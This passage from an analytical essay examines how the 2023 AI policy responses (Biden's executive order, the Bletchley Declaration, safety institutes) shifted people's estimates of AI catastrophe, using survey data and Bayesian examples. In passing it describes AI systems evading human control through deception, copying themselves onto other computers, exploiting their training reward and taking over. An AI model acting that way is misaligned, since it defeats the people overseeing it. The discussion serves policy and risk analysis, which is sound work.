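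The rest of her program was older than the statement. She asked the Parliament and the member states to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Negotiators agreed on its main terms in December 2023, and it entered into force in 2024. The speech is therefore good evidence that the warning had reached the EU's leaders, but weaker evidence that it had changed EU policy.

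Sunak gave the fullest response of any leader in a speech on October 26 at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced that the government was publishing its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. He warned that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also quoted the extinction statement.

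Sunak qualified this warning by saying that some experts thought such a loss of control would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it now. He wanted to act because the consequences would be extremely serious, however unlikely. This is a common argument for precautions against rare disasters, but it does not imply a high p(doom). A researcher who gave a 30% chance of catastrophe could be pleased that Sunak had mentioned extinction and still conclude that he considered it far less likely than they did.

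Sunak also said he would not regulate yet because he wanted to encourage innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something that people did not fully understand. Instead, the government would learn to test AI models itself, because, he said, companies should not be "marking their own homework" while competing to build the best models first. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test for social harms such as bias as well as the most extreme risks.

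### The American executive order

Four days later, on October 30, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The Federal Register, the American government's official journal, published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and must rely on powers Congress has already granted. For the rules on the largest models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. This let him create legal duties for AI companies without waiting for a new law.

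The order imposed these duties through the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days, until late January 2024, to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The term covers broadly useful models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

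The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets. The third example, "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", is the closest the order comes to the worries of alignment researchers. It overlaps with deceptive alignment, but it might also cover a person using an AI model to mislead the authorities. The order does not mention extinction. Its opening statement of purpose lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security.

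Officials needed a way to decide which models the rules covered before anyone had tested them, so the order used compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies to a model. Biden set these figures to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones:

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
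| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters in a single data center | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

The threshold for models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, is a thousand times lower than the general one. These models usually need much less computation than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed almost all of them.

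A cluster that only just met the reporting threshold would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold for models, at its theoretical maximum speed. It could pass the lower threshold for biological models in 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their maximum speed, so both would take longer. The government wanted to know about the clusters as well as the models because anyone who owned such a cluster could train a model large enough to report within weeks or months.

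The general threshold targeted the next generation of models. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training well below 10²⁶ operations, so the rule probably did not apply to any chatbot the public was using in October 2023.

Companies above the threshold had to provide three kinds of information and keep it up to date. The first covered current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. The second covered who owned and held the model's weights and how the companies secured those weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model. The third covered the results of red-team tests, in which people try to find dangerous abilities or flaws, and what the companies had done to make the model safer. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

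The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, attempts to influence events, and "self-replication or propagation". The last item covers Carlsmith's case of a system that copies itself onto other computers. Officials might learn of this ability from an early report while there was still time to respond.

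Until NIST finished its guidance, the order required companies to report only the results of tests they had already conducted, so a company that had not tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. A company that found something alarming could comply by describing the result to the government. The order did not require a license to train or release a model, make developers liable for harm, or give officials a new power to block a release. If a test had shown that a model could evade human control, the order would have ensured that the government knew, but officials would have had to rely on another law or on persuasion to stop the release.

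Biden did leave room for stronger rules. He told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction and to recommend how to regulate the training, release and use of the relevant models. He also asked for a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the models' safeguards. An executive order can do little more on subjects that need a new law, and the next president can easily cancel it. A later order revoked this one on January 20, 2025, according to the U.S. Code.

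Other provisions were meant to make dangerous uses of AI harder. Because someone could use synthetic DNA to build a pathogen, federal agencies that funded biological research would have to require researchers to buy it only from suppliers that screened their orders. The Department of Energy was to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI. The Secretary of Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

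Biden and his European counterparts were also trying to speed up AI. Biden's executive order made it easier for foreign AI experts to get American visas. In September, von der Leyen had offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models. Sunak was spending almost £1 billion on a supercomputer, roughly ten times the initial budget of the British taskforce. Some of that computing power could support safety research, but someone estimating the risk would have to consider both whether these policies shortened AI timelines and whether the new safeguards improved the societal response.

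### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections, arguing that no serious strategy could ignore one of the leading AI powers. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration on the first day. The countries included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya.

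*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, concerns "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It also covers some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. The countries accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

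They also recognized risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This brought a central idea of alignment research into a diplomatic text that both the United States and China had approved. They gave a reason that would also be familiar to alignment researchers, which is that people do not fully understand these models' capabilities and so find them hard to predict. But the declaration does not mention extinction or indicate how likely a catastrophe might be.

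The countries promised to identify the risks they shared, build up the science, and develop policies suited to those risks. They expected these policies to differ between countries and wanted regulation to be "pro-innovation and proportionate". They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. None of them agreed to limit the training of new models, submit to inspection or meet a deadline. The United States and China agreed that there was a common danger, but neither gave up anything to reduce it, so the declaration provides only limited evidence on Grace's question about whether rivals could trust each other to hold back.

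In the declaration, the countries said that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, for example by testing them. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous abilities. The UK government told Parliament that it had also encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Several companies did so. A published policy lets outsiders check whether a company is following it, but each company still chose what to promise and what would happen if it failed.

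### Testing agreements and the safety institutes

On the second day, Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that "like-minded governments" and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. This agreement was separate from the declaration China had signed. The companies present also agreed to give Britain deeper access to their models. Sunak wanted the British institute to be ready to assess the next generation of models before companies deployed them in 2024.

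Government testing could correct a weakness in the American reporting rules, which relied on companies to look for dangers in their own products. An independent team might find dangers that a developer had missed or had not wanted to find. But companies chose whether to give access, and a government could do little if one withheld a model or ignored the results. Such tests can also miss deceptive alignment.

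Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute to carry out these evaluations. Sunak credited the plan to himself and Kamala Harris, the American vice president. The American institute became part of NIST, and the British one developed out of the taskforce that Sunak had set up in the spring. In October, he had described the taskforce as a £100 million investment and said this was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. In May, however, the government had also wanted the taskforce to help public services use AI, so the money was not originally for safety alone. Sunak did not state a separate budget for either institute in his October or November speech.

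The summit also produced a plan for a report on the state of AI science. Bengio agreed to lead the first edition, and every country present promised to nominate experts to work on it. Sunak took the idea from the IPCC, as von der Leyen had in September. The report would give governments a shared account of the evidence to use in policy debates, but they would still have to decide what to do, and the IPCC's history suggests that governments may accept a scientific assessment and still act slowly.

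Sunak said that the Bletchley summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea would host a second summit within six months and France another about a year after Bletchley.

### The year's events compared

The clearest references to extinction came in appeals and speeches that created no obligations. Biden's executive order, the only measure with legal force, referred to AI evading human control and replicating itself.

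| Date in 2023 | Event | Reference to extinction or loss of control | Whom it bound | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 22 | Pause letter | "Loss of control of our civilization" | Nobody | Public appeal |
| May 16 | Senate hearing | Blumenthal quoted Altman on the threat to humanity's existence | Nobody | Testimony |
| May 24 | Sunak's meeting with three AI executives | "Existential threats" | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to cooperate | Voluntary |
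| May 30 | Extinction statement | Extinction, ranked with pandemics and nuclear war | Nobody | Public appeal |
| July 21 | White House commitments | Presented as promises on safety, security and trust | Seven companies | Voluntary |
| September 13 | Von der Leyen's address | Quoted the extinction statement in full | Nobody | Speech proposing an international panel |
| October 26 | Sunak's Royal Society speech | Quoted the extinction statement; called complete loss of control an unlikely but extreme case | Nobody | Speech announcing a government testing institute |
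| October 30 | US executive order | Evasion of human control; self-replication | Federal agencies and, through the Commerce Department, developers of the largest models and owners of large clusters | Legal duty to report |
| November 1 | Bletchley Declaration | "Catastrophic" harm; "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the European Union | Political promise with no penalties |
| November 2 | Agreement on testing before release | Sunak named loss of control among the risks discussed at the summit | Participating governments and companies | Voluntary |

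## Who lowered their risk estimates in 2023, and by how much?

A few people who follow AI risk closely said the government response had lowered their estimates in 2023. The only one who gave figures lowered theirs from about 30% to about 25%. Others were amazed by the response but did not say whether it changed their p(doom). Surveys of AI researchers show no fall over the same period, though they could easily have missed one.

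### Two accounts of a lower estimate

Around the end of 2023, some effective altruists discussed online how the year in AI had changed their minds. One, who was about to join the British AI Safety Institute, had lowered their p(doom) from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously in a way this person had not predicted.

Their timelines had stayed the same. The only GPT-4 ability that had really surprised them was handling images as well as text. They called governments' reaction a double surprise, because GPT-4 had clearly startled officials much more than it had startled them.

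With timelines fixed, the participant's estimate fell from 30% to 25%, a cut of one sixth. Lowering the probability that society fails from 60% to 50% would produce the same cut if nothing else changed. But the participant had also become less worried about misalignment over the next five years, because language models did not seem to pursue goals of their own by default, and more worried about people misusing them. The five-point fall may therefore partly reflect opinions about the technology. The participant also expected much of the benefit of government work to come later, from building expertise in policy and evaluations before anyone urgently needed it.

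Another participant reported a "moderate, but not massive" fall and gave no figures. They credited a dramatic shift in the Overton window, the range of policies and opinions that people can voice in mainstream politics without being dismissed. They had grown far more optimistic about policy, especially evaluations, because both governments and companies seemed open to them. The fall was only moderate because their timelines had also shortened.

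This participant had also stopped worrying that the AI safety community might be cranks, now that Hinton and Bengio supported it. If eminent scientists agree that a danger is real, it is more likely to be real, so their support should lower a p(doom) only to the extent that it makes officials and companies act.

ChatGPT had also made the participant more optimistic about alignment, specifically about training an AI to behave reasonably in normal situations. A follow-up comment in the thread partly retracted this, citing a former DeepMind employee who had found that larger models were better at exploiting the program that scores their answers during training. Without figures for each factor, nobody can tell how much of the moderate fall in the risk estimate was due to the government response.

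In an earlier discussion, in spring 2023, people described how language models had affected their p(doom), mostly giving reasons to do with the technology. One lowered their estimate despite shorter timelines, because it now seemed more likely that an AI would understand what people mean by "good" before it could seriously deceive them. Several others reported increases or no change. One said their only update was that more people might now see the problem. The pause letter was new then, and the executive order and the Bletchley summit were still months away.

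### The reaction to the executive order

After Biden signed the executive order on October 30, Aaron Bergman, who writes about effective altruism, asked online whether he was crazy to find it so good. He thought that someone five years earlier would have given the federal government about a 1% chance of doing at least this well relative to AI progress.

David Manheim, a risk researcher, felt the same way, but only about worlds where there is no fast takeoff soon and safe AI is possible. He was increasingly convinced that humanity in those worlds was getting into a position to address the risks robustly, though he said it could still very possibly fail. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, agreed that the policy response was much better than expected, and said that AI capabilities were also advancing faster than expected.

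None of the three gave a risk estimate in this exchange, so it is evidence that they were surprised, but not that their p(doom) fell. Manheim was optimistic about the third factor, the societal response, in worlds where timelines and alignment allow it to matter, so someone who shared his optimism but thought safe AI was probably impossible would still have a very high p(doom).

Schubert, who had been criticizing "sleepwalk bias" since 2016, replied that if people really thought the response was in the 99th percentile of what they would have expected in 2018, their models had been seriously wrong. He suggested that they might need to rethink these issues comprehensively.

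### What should a 1% surprise change?

Schubert's reply is an informal use of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(theory | event) = P(theory) × P(event | theory) / P(event)

An event shifts belief towards the theories that made it likely. Suppose that in 2018 someone gave a 2% chance to the theory that governments respond strongly once they can see a danger. They thought an executive order this good had a 30% chance if the theory was true, and a 1% chance overall. When the order appears, their probability for the theory should rise from 2% to 60% (0.02 × 0.30 / 0.01).

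The size of the shift depends on what the alternative theories predicted. If the order had been only 2% likely under the strong-response theory, the person's belief in that theory would have risen only from 2% to 4%. They could then reasonably attribute most of the outcome to luck, such as having an unusually interested president. Luck was a less convincing explanation in 2023 because Schubert, Martin and Barnett had all argued beforehand that societies tend to react strongly to frightening developments.

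Even a large change of mind about governments may have only a modest effect on a risk estimate. Suppose the same person thinks society fails 90% of the time if governments are inattentive and 60% of the time if they respond strongly, since a strong response can still be a bad one. If their probability of a strong response rises from 2% to 60%, the average chance of failure falls from about 89% to 72%. If the other two factors stay the same, a p(doom) of 30% falls to about 24%.

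These numbers are made up, but they produce a drop close to the forum participant's five points. Someone could therefore have been badly wrong about governments and still change their p(doom) only slightly. Schubert criticized the theory and didn't say how far anyone's p(doom) should drop. People who had already allowed for laws and public alarm had less to revise.

The 1% is also questionable because Bergman came up with it after seeing the order and defined the event by what had just happened. Governments could have surprised people in many ways in 2023, so something unlikely was bound to happen. A fairer test would list possible measures in advance and count the ones that failed to appear, including the licensing law that Altman had asked Congress for.

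Some people revised their theories without giving a new p(doom). In another online discussion, one person argued that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT and should correct for the mistake more than they were. Perhaps they had relied too much on their own detailed models or given too much weight to a fast takeoff.

One person who replied admitted they had been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. They now thought an older post was wrong to predict business as usual, because recent developments had alarmed a good number of people and really changed the situation. They resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works when he didn't back it up with a clear model. But they thought it was too early to say how much pessimism had been justified, since governments might still intervene in ways that made things catastrophically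 worse.

### Did estimates fall more widely?

After the executive order and the summit, one effective altruist checked four questions about AI risk on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They saw no significant fall in the forecasts. If anything, the estimated risk seemed to have gone up. The check was very rough, since they only looked at the last part of each graph and little more than a week had passed.

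Commenters suggested several explanations. The forecasters might have needed more time, or they might have expected all along that governments would get involved. More pessimistic people might also have joined the site, which would raise the average even if every existing member had become more hopeful.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which Grace leads. According to its *FAQ*, she has run its survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 results, from researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The 2024 results did not appear until September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio covered them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

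| Fieldwork | Respondents | Median risk | Year by which full machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The risk column gives the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Only some respondents received this exact question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) puts their number at 1,321 for the 2023 survey and their mean answer at 16.2%. The last column is about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

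Between 2022 and 2023, the median risk estimate stayed at 5% while the expected date of full machine intelligence moved twelve years earlier. The risk question has no deadline, so an earlier date does not necessarily raise the estimate, and the unchanged median does not show that confidence in governments offset the shorter timelines. A researcher who answered in early October 2023 could have known about the pause letter and the extinction statement, but not about the executive order or the Bletchley Declaration, which came later.

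The doubling of the median by December 2024 exaggerates the change in estimates, so it is weaker evidence against a general fall than it seems. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or higher, even if hardly anyone has changed their mind. In Portfolio's figures for the 2024 survey, which combine three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. For 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% did, depending on the wording. The mean rose by only about two points, to 18.3%.

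A survey this large could detect a fall like the forum participant's only if it were widespread. Individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). If their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 25 points, the difference between the means of two surveys with 1,300 answers each would have a margin of error of about two points. If every researcher had cut their estimate by a sixth, the mean would have dropped from 16.2% to 13.5%, which is just enough to detect. If only one in five had done so, the mean would have dropped by about half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

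The main problem is that these surveys weren't designed to measure the effect of governments, and a bigger sample would not solve it. Respondents give a single estimate of total risk, which does not separate the societal response from alignment difficulty. Many machine learning researchers may also never have assumed that humanity would pay little attention to AI risk, in which case they had no such mistake to correct.

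The same news could even move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. Carlsmith noted that people may reasonably worry more when they unexpectedly see concerned experts sign letters and quit their jobs. A researcher who had never thought much about AI risk might have raised their estimate on hearing Hinton's warning, while a safety researcher who already agreed with him might have lowered theirs because a prime minister was now listening to Hinton.

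The wording of a question can affect a forecast much more than a year of news. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the expected date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It adds that participating researchers may be unusually optimistic about their field's potential.

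Most people AI Impacts contacts do not take part. In 2024 it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from.

Some people from those companies have given much higher figures. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and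 acknowledges that they are not a representative sample. The interviews also include no earlier estimates to compare with the 2026 ones.

Forecasting tournaments could provide a better test, because their organizers can return to the same people. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants made forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. They included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of their estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Because their estimates varied so widely, comparing this group with a different one after 2023 would reveal very little. It would have been much more informative to ask the same people again after Bletchley, with a separate estimate for each factor.

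Figures for people who work on existential risk have similar limits. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a mean of 34%. The median happens to match the forum participant's lowered estimate, but we can't infer from it what those 59 people believed in 2022.

People who choose to discuss AI risk may also differ greatly from AI researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience of a public discussion at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was around 50%, ten times the median among researchers in 2023, although the organizers had changed the question slightly and asked it more than two years later. A forum thread about changed estimates also attracts people who have changed theirs, while someone whose p(doom)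 was 30% in both January and December has little reason to post.

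## How can good news about governments leave a risk estimate unchanged, or raise it?

Good news about governments lowers a person's risk estimate only if it is better than the average of what they had expected. A modest chance of an excellent response can raise that average a lot, so merely decent news may fall below it. In a 2023 online discussion, two people agreed that events had gone better than they had predicted, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, had become less worried while the other person had become more worried.

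### Kokotajlo's three futures

When Kokotajlo gave his p(doom) as 70%, someone remembered him saying 85% shortly before and asked what had changed. He did not dispute the earlier figure, but said he was much less certain about his p(doom) than about his timelines. In another discussion while he was at OpenAI, he put it at about 80%, so the size of the fall is approximate.

A fall from 85% to 70% is a bigger change of mind than the fall from 30% to 25% that another forum participant reported, and not only in percentage points. One person in Kokotajlo's discussion argued for comparing probabilities by the logarithm of their odds, which measures how much evidence it takes to get from one to the other. Kokotajlo's odds of catastrophe fell from 17:3 to 7:3, a factor of about 2.4, while the other participant's fell by a factor of about 1.3. On the logarithmic scale, Kokotajlo moved about three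 and a half times as far.

He gave several reasons. Hinton and Bengio had said publicly that they were worried. He thought the pause letter and Yudkowsky's podcast interviews were incompetent efforts, but the public and elites had received them better than he expected. The big labs, especially OpenAI, had said repeatedly that superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. OpenAI was also paying more attention to these issues internally, and there had been some progress in alignment and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

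Kokotajlo was using the reactions of scientists, companies and the public, rather than anything a government had done, to predict how governments would act later. He described three possible outcomes.

In the first scenario, the companies unite, insist that AGI is safe and dismiss the people worried about it as fanatics. The government believes the companies until it is too late. Kokotajlo thought the world was on track to rule this out.

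In the second, the government passes regulation meant to fix the problem, but it neither does so nor significantly delays dangerous AGI. Technology companies might weaken the rules to protect their products and research, or everyone might find reasons not to slow down because of competition with China. He still considered this the most likely bad future.

In the third, good regulation stops people from building the dangerous kinds of AGI for years, which leaves time for more work on alignment and governance. He now thought this was somewhat more likely.

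Ruling out a future where the government believes the companies barely lowers a risk estimate if all of that future's probability moves to one where the government passes useless rules. If catastrophe is 95% likely in the first future and 90% likely in the second, moving 20 points of probability from the first to the second lowers the total risk by only one point. For Kokotajlo's estimate to fall by 15 points, a good outcome had to become more likely.

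Other figures he gave in the discussion suggest how much more likely he thought coordination had become. He put the chance of humans coordinating for several years to avoid building dangerous AI at about 20%, which he said was roughly two thirds of his hope. Most of the rest came from finding a simple goal, such as honesty, that developers could train an AI to have. His 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe was therefore about 20 points for coordination and 10 for everything else. If those 10 points had not changed since he put the chance of catastrophe at 85%, coordination had risen from about 5 points to 20. He had called coordination only "somewhat more likely", so the technical progress he mentioned may explain part of the 15-point change.

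He did not think the year's bad news should cancel this out, because he had already expected it. In 2021 he had written a scenario in which AI took over in 2027, and AI capabilities were following its trend almost exactly. He had also expected the other big companies to take AI seriously and start racing.

### Why did someone else become more worried?

The other participant also thought things were going better than their median prediction. But their p(doom) had risen, which they called paradoxical. Much of their hope had rested on especially good futures, and those had disappeared along with the especially bad ones.

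In one of these good futures, AI capabilities stalled before reaching human level, which is a question of timelines rather than governments. The participant gave no figures, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from losing that possibility.

The other was that humanity would handle the risk especially competently. The participant had hoped that by this stage the leading laboratories would be talking clearly about existential risk in public and making serious efforts not to race each other. The participant had also hoped for a more competent public debate about AI takeover, including finished proposals for regulation, and for many people to be taking less obvious dangers than takeover seriously.

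Kokotajlo and this participant were looking at some of the same evidence. Kokotajlo was encouraged that the laboratories had said AI might kill everyone, because he had feared they would deny it. The other participant was disappointed, having hoped for clearer statements and for companies that tried to avoid a race.

Kokotajlo replied that he had basically decided by 2021 that both of these good futures were very unlikely.

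### Four possible responses

An invented example shows how both of them could be right. Ana and Ben agree on how risky the world would be after each of four possible government responses, but they disagree about how likely each response is.

| Response | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Ana's probability for it | Ben's probability for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| Poor | 55% | 30% | 35% |
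| Fair | 50% | 20% | 28% |
| Excellent | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| **Total risk** | | **45.5%** | **54.4%** |

They then learn that the response is fair, which is better than both of their median forecasts, since each had given more than half of their probability to a poor response or worse. Ana's risk estimate still rises from 45.5% to 50%, while Ben's falls from 54.4% to 50%, and neither has made a mistake.

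From the median, they can only tell whether the news is in the better or worse half of what they expected. A risk estimate is an average, so it also depends on how much better or worse each possibility is. Ana had given a 20% chance to a response that would almost have removed the danger, and without that possibility her estimate would have started at about 56%. Ben had given such a response almost no chance. With the risks in the table, news of a fair response raises someone's estimate if they had given an excellent response more than about an 11% chance, and lowers it if they had given it less. This assumes they divide the remaining probability roughly as Ana or Ben does.

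A single piece of news about governments rarely settles how good their response will be. Suppose Ana and Ben first learn only that the response will not be very bad, perhaps because a prime minister has started talking about extinction. Later they learn that it will not be excellent either.

| What they have learned | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 45.5% | 54.4% |
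| The response is not very bad | 39.3% | 51.3% |
| It is not excellent either | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| It is fair | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Ana becomes more hopeful at first, then more worried than she was at the start. Anyone who asked her only after the first piece of news would think governments had greatly reassured her. Ben's estimate changes much less and ends lower than it began.

The example depends on a fair response helping very little. It leaves a 50% risk, only ten points lower than a very bad response does, and nearly all the benefit comes from improving a fair response to an excellent one. If the four risks were instead 60%, 40%, 20% and 5%, Ana would start at 35% and Ben at about 41%, and news of a fair response would lower both estimates to 20%. So Ana has reason to become more worried only if she believes both that an excellent response had a real chance and that halfway measures do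 little good. People who think alignment is very hard are more likely to believe the second, because weak rules would not give researchers enough time to find a solution that takes many years.

Kokotajlo was more like Ben. He had already given up on the best futures, so ruling them out did not raise his estimate. But his estimate fell by much more than Ben's four points. News of a fair response rules out the excellent one that Ben still had some hope for, while Kokotajlo still thought that effective regulation might come and had become more confident that it would.

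The other participant's argument is weaker if the missing signs of competence could still appear later. Companies that did not try to avoid a race in 2023 might try after a frightening accident, and a legislature could draft a proposal the next year. The participant's risk estimate should rise only to the extent that the lack of an early competent response makes a later one less likely. It probably does, since countries and companies that start badly have less time to recover, but neither participant tried to estimate how much less likely.

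### What if the good news was predictable?

In a 2023 essay that discusses how estimates should change over time, Carlsmith gives a rule for expected news. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. They can still know which way their estimate will probably move.

Ana, for example, can predict before she hears anything that her estimate will probably rise, because she gives a combined probability of 80% to the three responses, out of four, that would leave her more worried than she is now. This expectation is reasonable because there is also a 20% chance that her estimate drops to 5%.

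A person makes a mistake if they expect their estimate to move in one direction on average but don't adjust it now. Carlsmith describes someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of doom at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their estimate today should be 42%. If they say 10% because GPT-6 does not feel real yet, they are ignoring their own belief that it will probably be scary smart.

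People who thought governments would eventually take AI risk seriously could make the opposite mistake. Suppose someone in 2020 put the risk at 30% if governments took it seriously and at 60% if they never did. If this person thought there was a 90% chance that governments would, their overall estimate should have been 33%, and the news that it had happened should lower that estimate by only three points. If they thought the chance was only 10%, their estimate should have been 57%, and the same news should lower it by 27 points. A small change after 2023 can therefore mean that a person had already judged governments correctly.

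One person who discussed the matter with Kokotajlo would have expected doom if humanity made only small efforts to avoid it, but they expected substantial efforts, which lowered their estimate to about 20–30%. Because they had assumed a response before seeing much of one, more evidence of effort would mainly confirm their assumption. They would have had more reason to change their estimate if governments had stayed silent.

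If government silence would have raised someone's risk estimate, an active response has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly. Someone who thinks governments are useless might say that silence would have proved them right and that the actual laws are only for show, so their estimate should rise or stay the same either way. It can stay the same in both cases if government action makes no difference to the risk, but it cannot rise in both. Carlsmith overheard a similar mistake in 2018, when someone worried about AI said they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort.

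People can also count the same bad news more than once. In the spring 2023 discussion of language models, one commenter's p(doom) had risen mainly because powerful models were proving cheap and widely available, and because the commenter took the program ChaosGPT as proof that an AI can pursue any goal. The commenter was also disappointed that public commentators had gone straight from calling AI doom science fiction to saying it wouldn't happen. Another participant warned against raising p(doom) every time people are irrational, because anyone who expected irrational reactions has already included them in their estimate. The same applies to good news, so a person who expected prime ministers to worry about AI should not lower their estimate again each time another one does.

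Carlsmith's 50% limit on expecting a probability to double also applies to the chance of survival. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe doubled from 15% to 30%, so he could consistently have thought beforehand that such an improvement was fairly likely. But a person who is 99.99% sure of doom must be more than 99% sure that their estimate will never fall to 99%. Carlsmith asks such people whether they really have so little hope of becoming more hopeful.

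He did not want anyone to defend an old figure just to look consistent. He had raised his own 5% because it implied that he would feel about 92% sure of surviving once the relevant AI systems existed, and on reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that. He suspected that he had been wrong in 2021, and he thought it best to say "oops". Likewise, someone who had expected governments to take AI risk seriously, but whose p(doom) assumed they never would, could make a large correction in 2023. The correction might be right, but most of the evidence for it would have been available earlier.

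A more recent article, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, separates these two kinds of change with figures. By 2026, its author had become more optimistic that humans could identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over. Several warning shots had drawn the attention of companies and officials, which made a sudden jump from harmless systems to lethal ones seem less likely. The author still gave humans only a 30% chance of succeeding, and the author's p(doom) had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year.

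Most of this rise came from a change in method. The writer first estimates the risk from their own arguments, and that estimate had risen from 37.5% to 42.2% because other changes outweighed the better government response. They had previously cut this figure by more than a factor of ten, partly because AI developers and government officials, who presumably knew most, did not seem alarmed. They now considered that naive, and instead gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters' median estimate of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% to their own figure. With the new weights, the previous year's estimate would have been about 15.5%, so the year's events account for only about two of the fourteen points.

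## Did the events of 2023 show that effective regulation would come by default?

The events of 2023 were good evidence that governments would pay attention to AI risk before AI caused serious harm. They were weaker evidence that governments would write effective rules, or would do so without pressure from people worried about extinction. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, thought these stronger conclusions were mostly justified too. He published the essay on November 1, two days after Biden signed the executive order and on the first day of the Bletchley summit. It started long arguments on LessWrong and on a forum for effective altruists.

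### Barnett's argument

Barnett began by pointing out that scientists had signed the extinction statement, senators had questioned Altman and Biden had signed his order while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Since governments had already reacted this strongly, he expected them to react more strongly once AI was a large part of everyday life.

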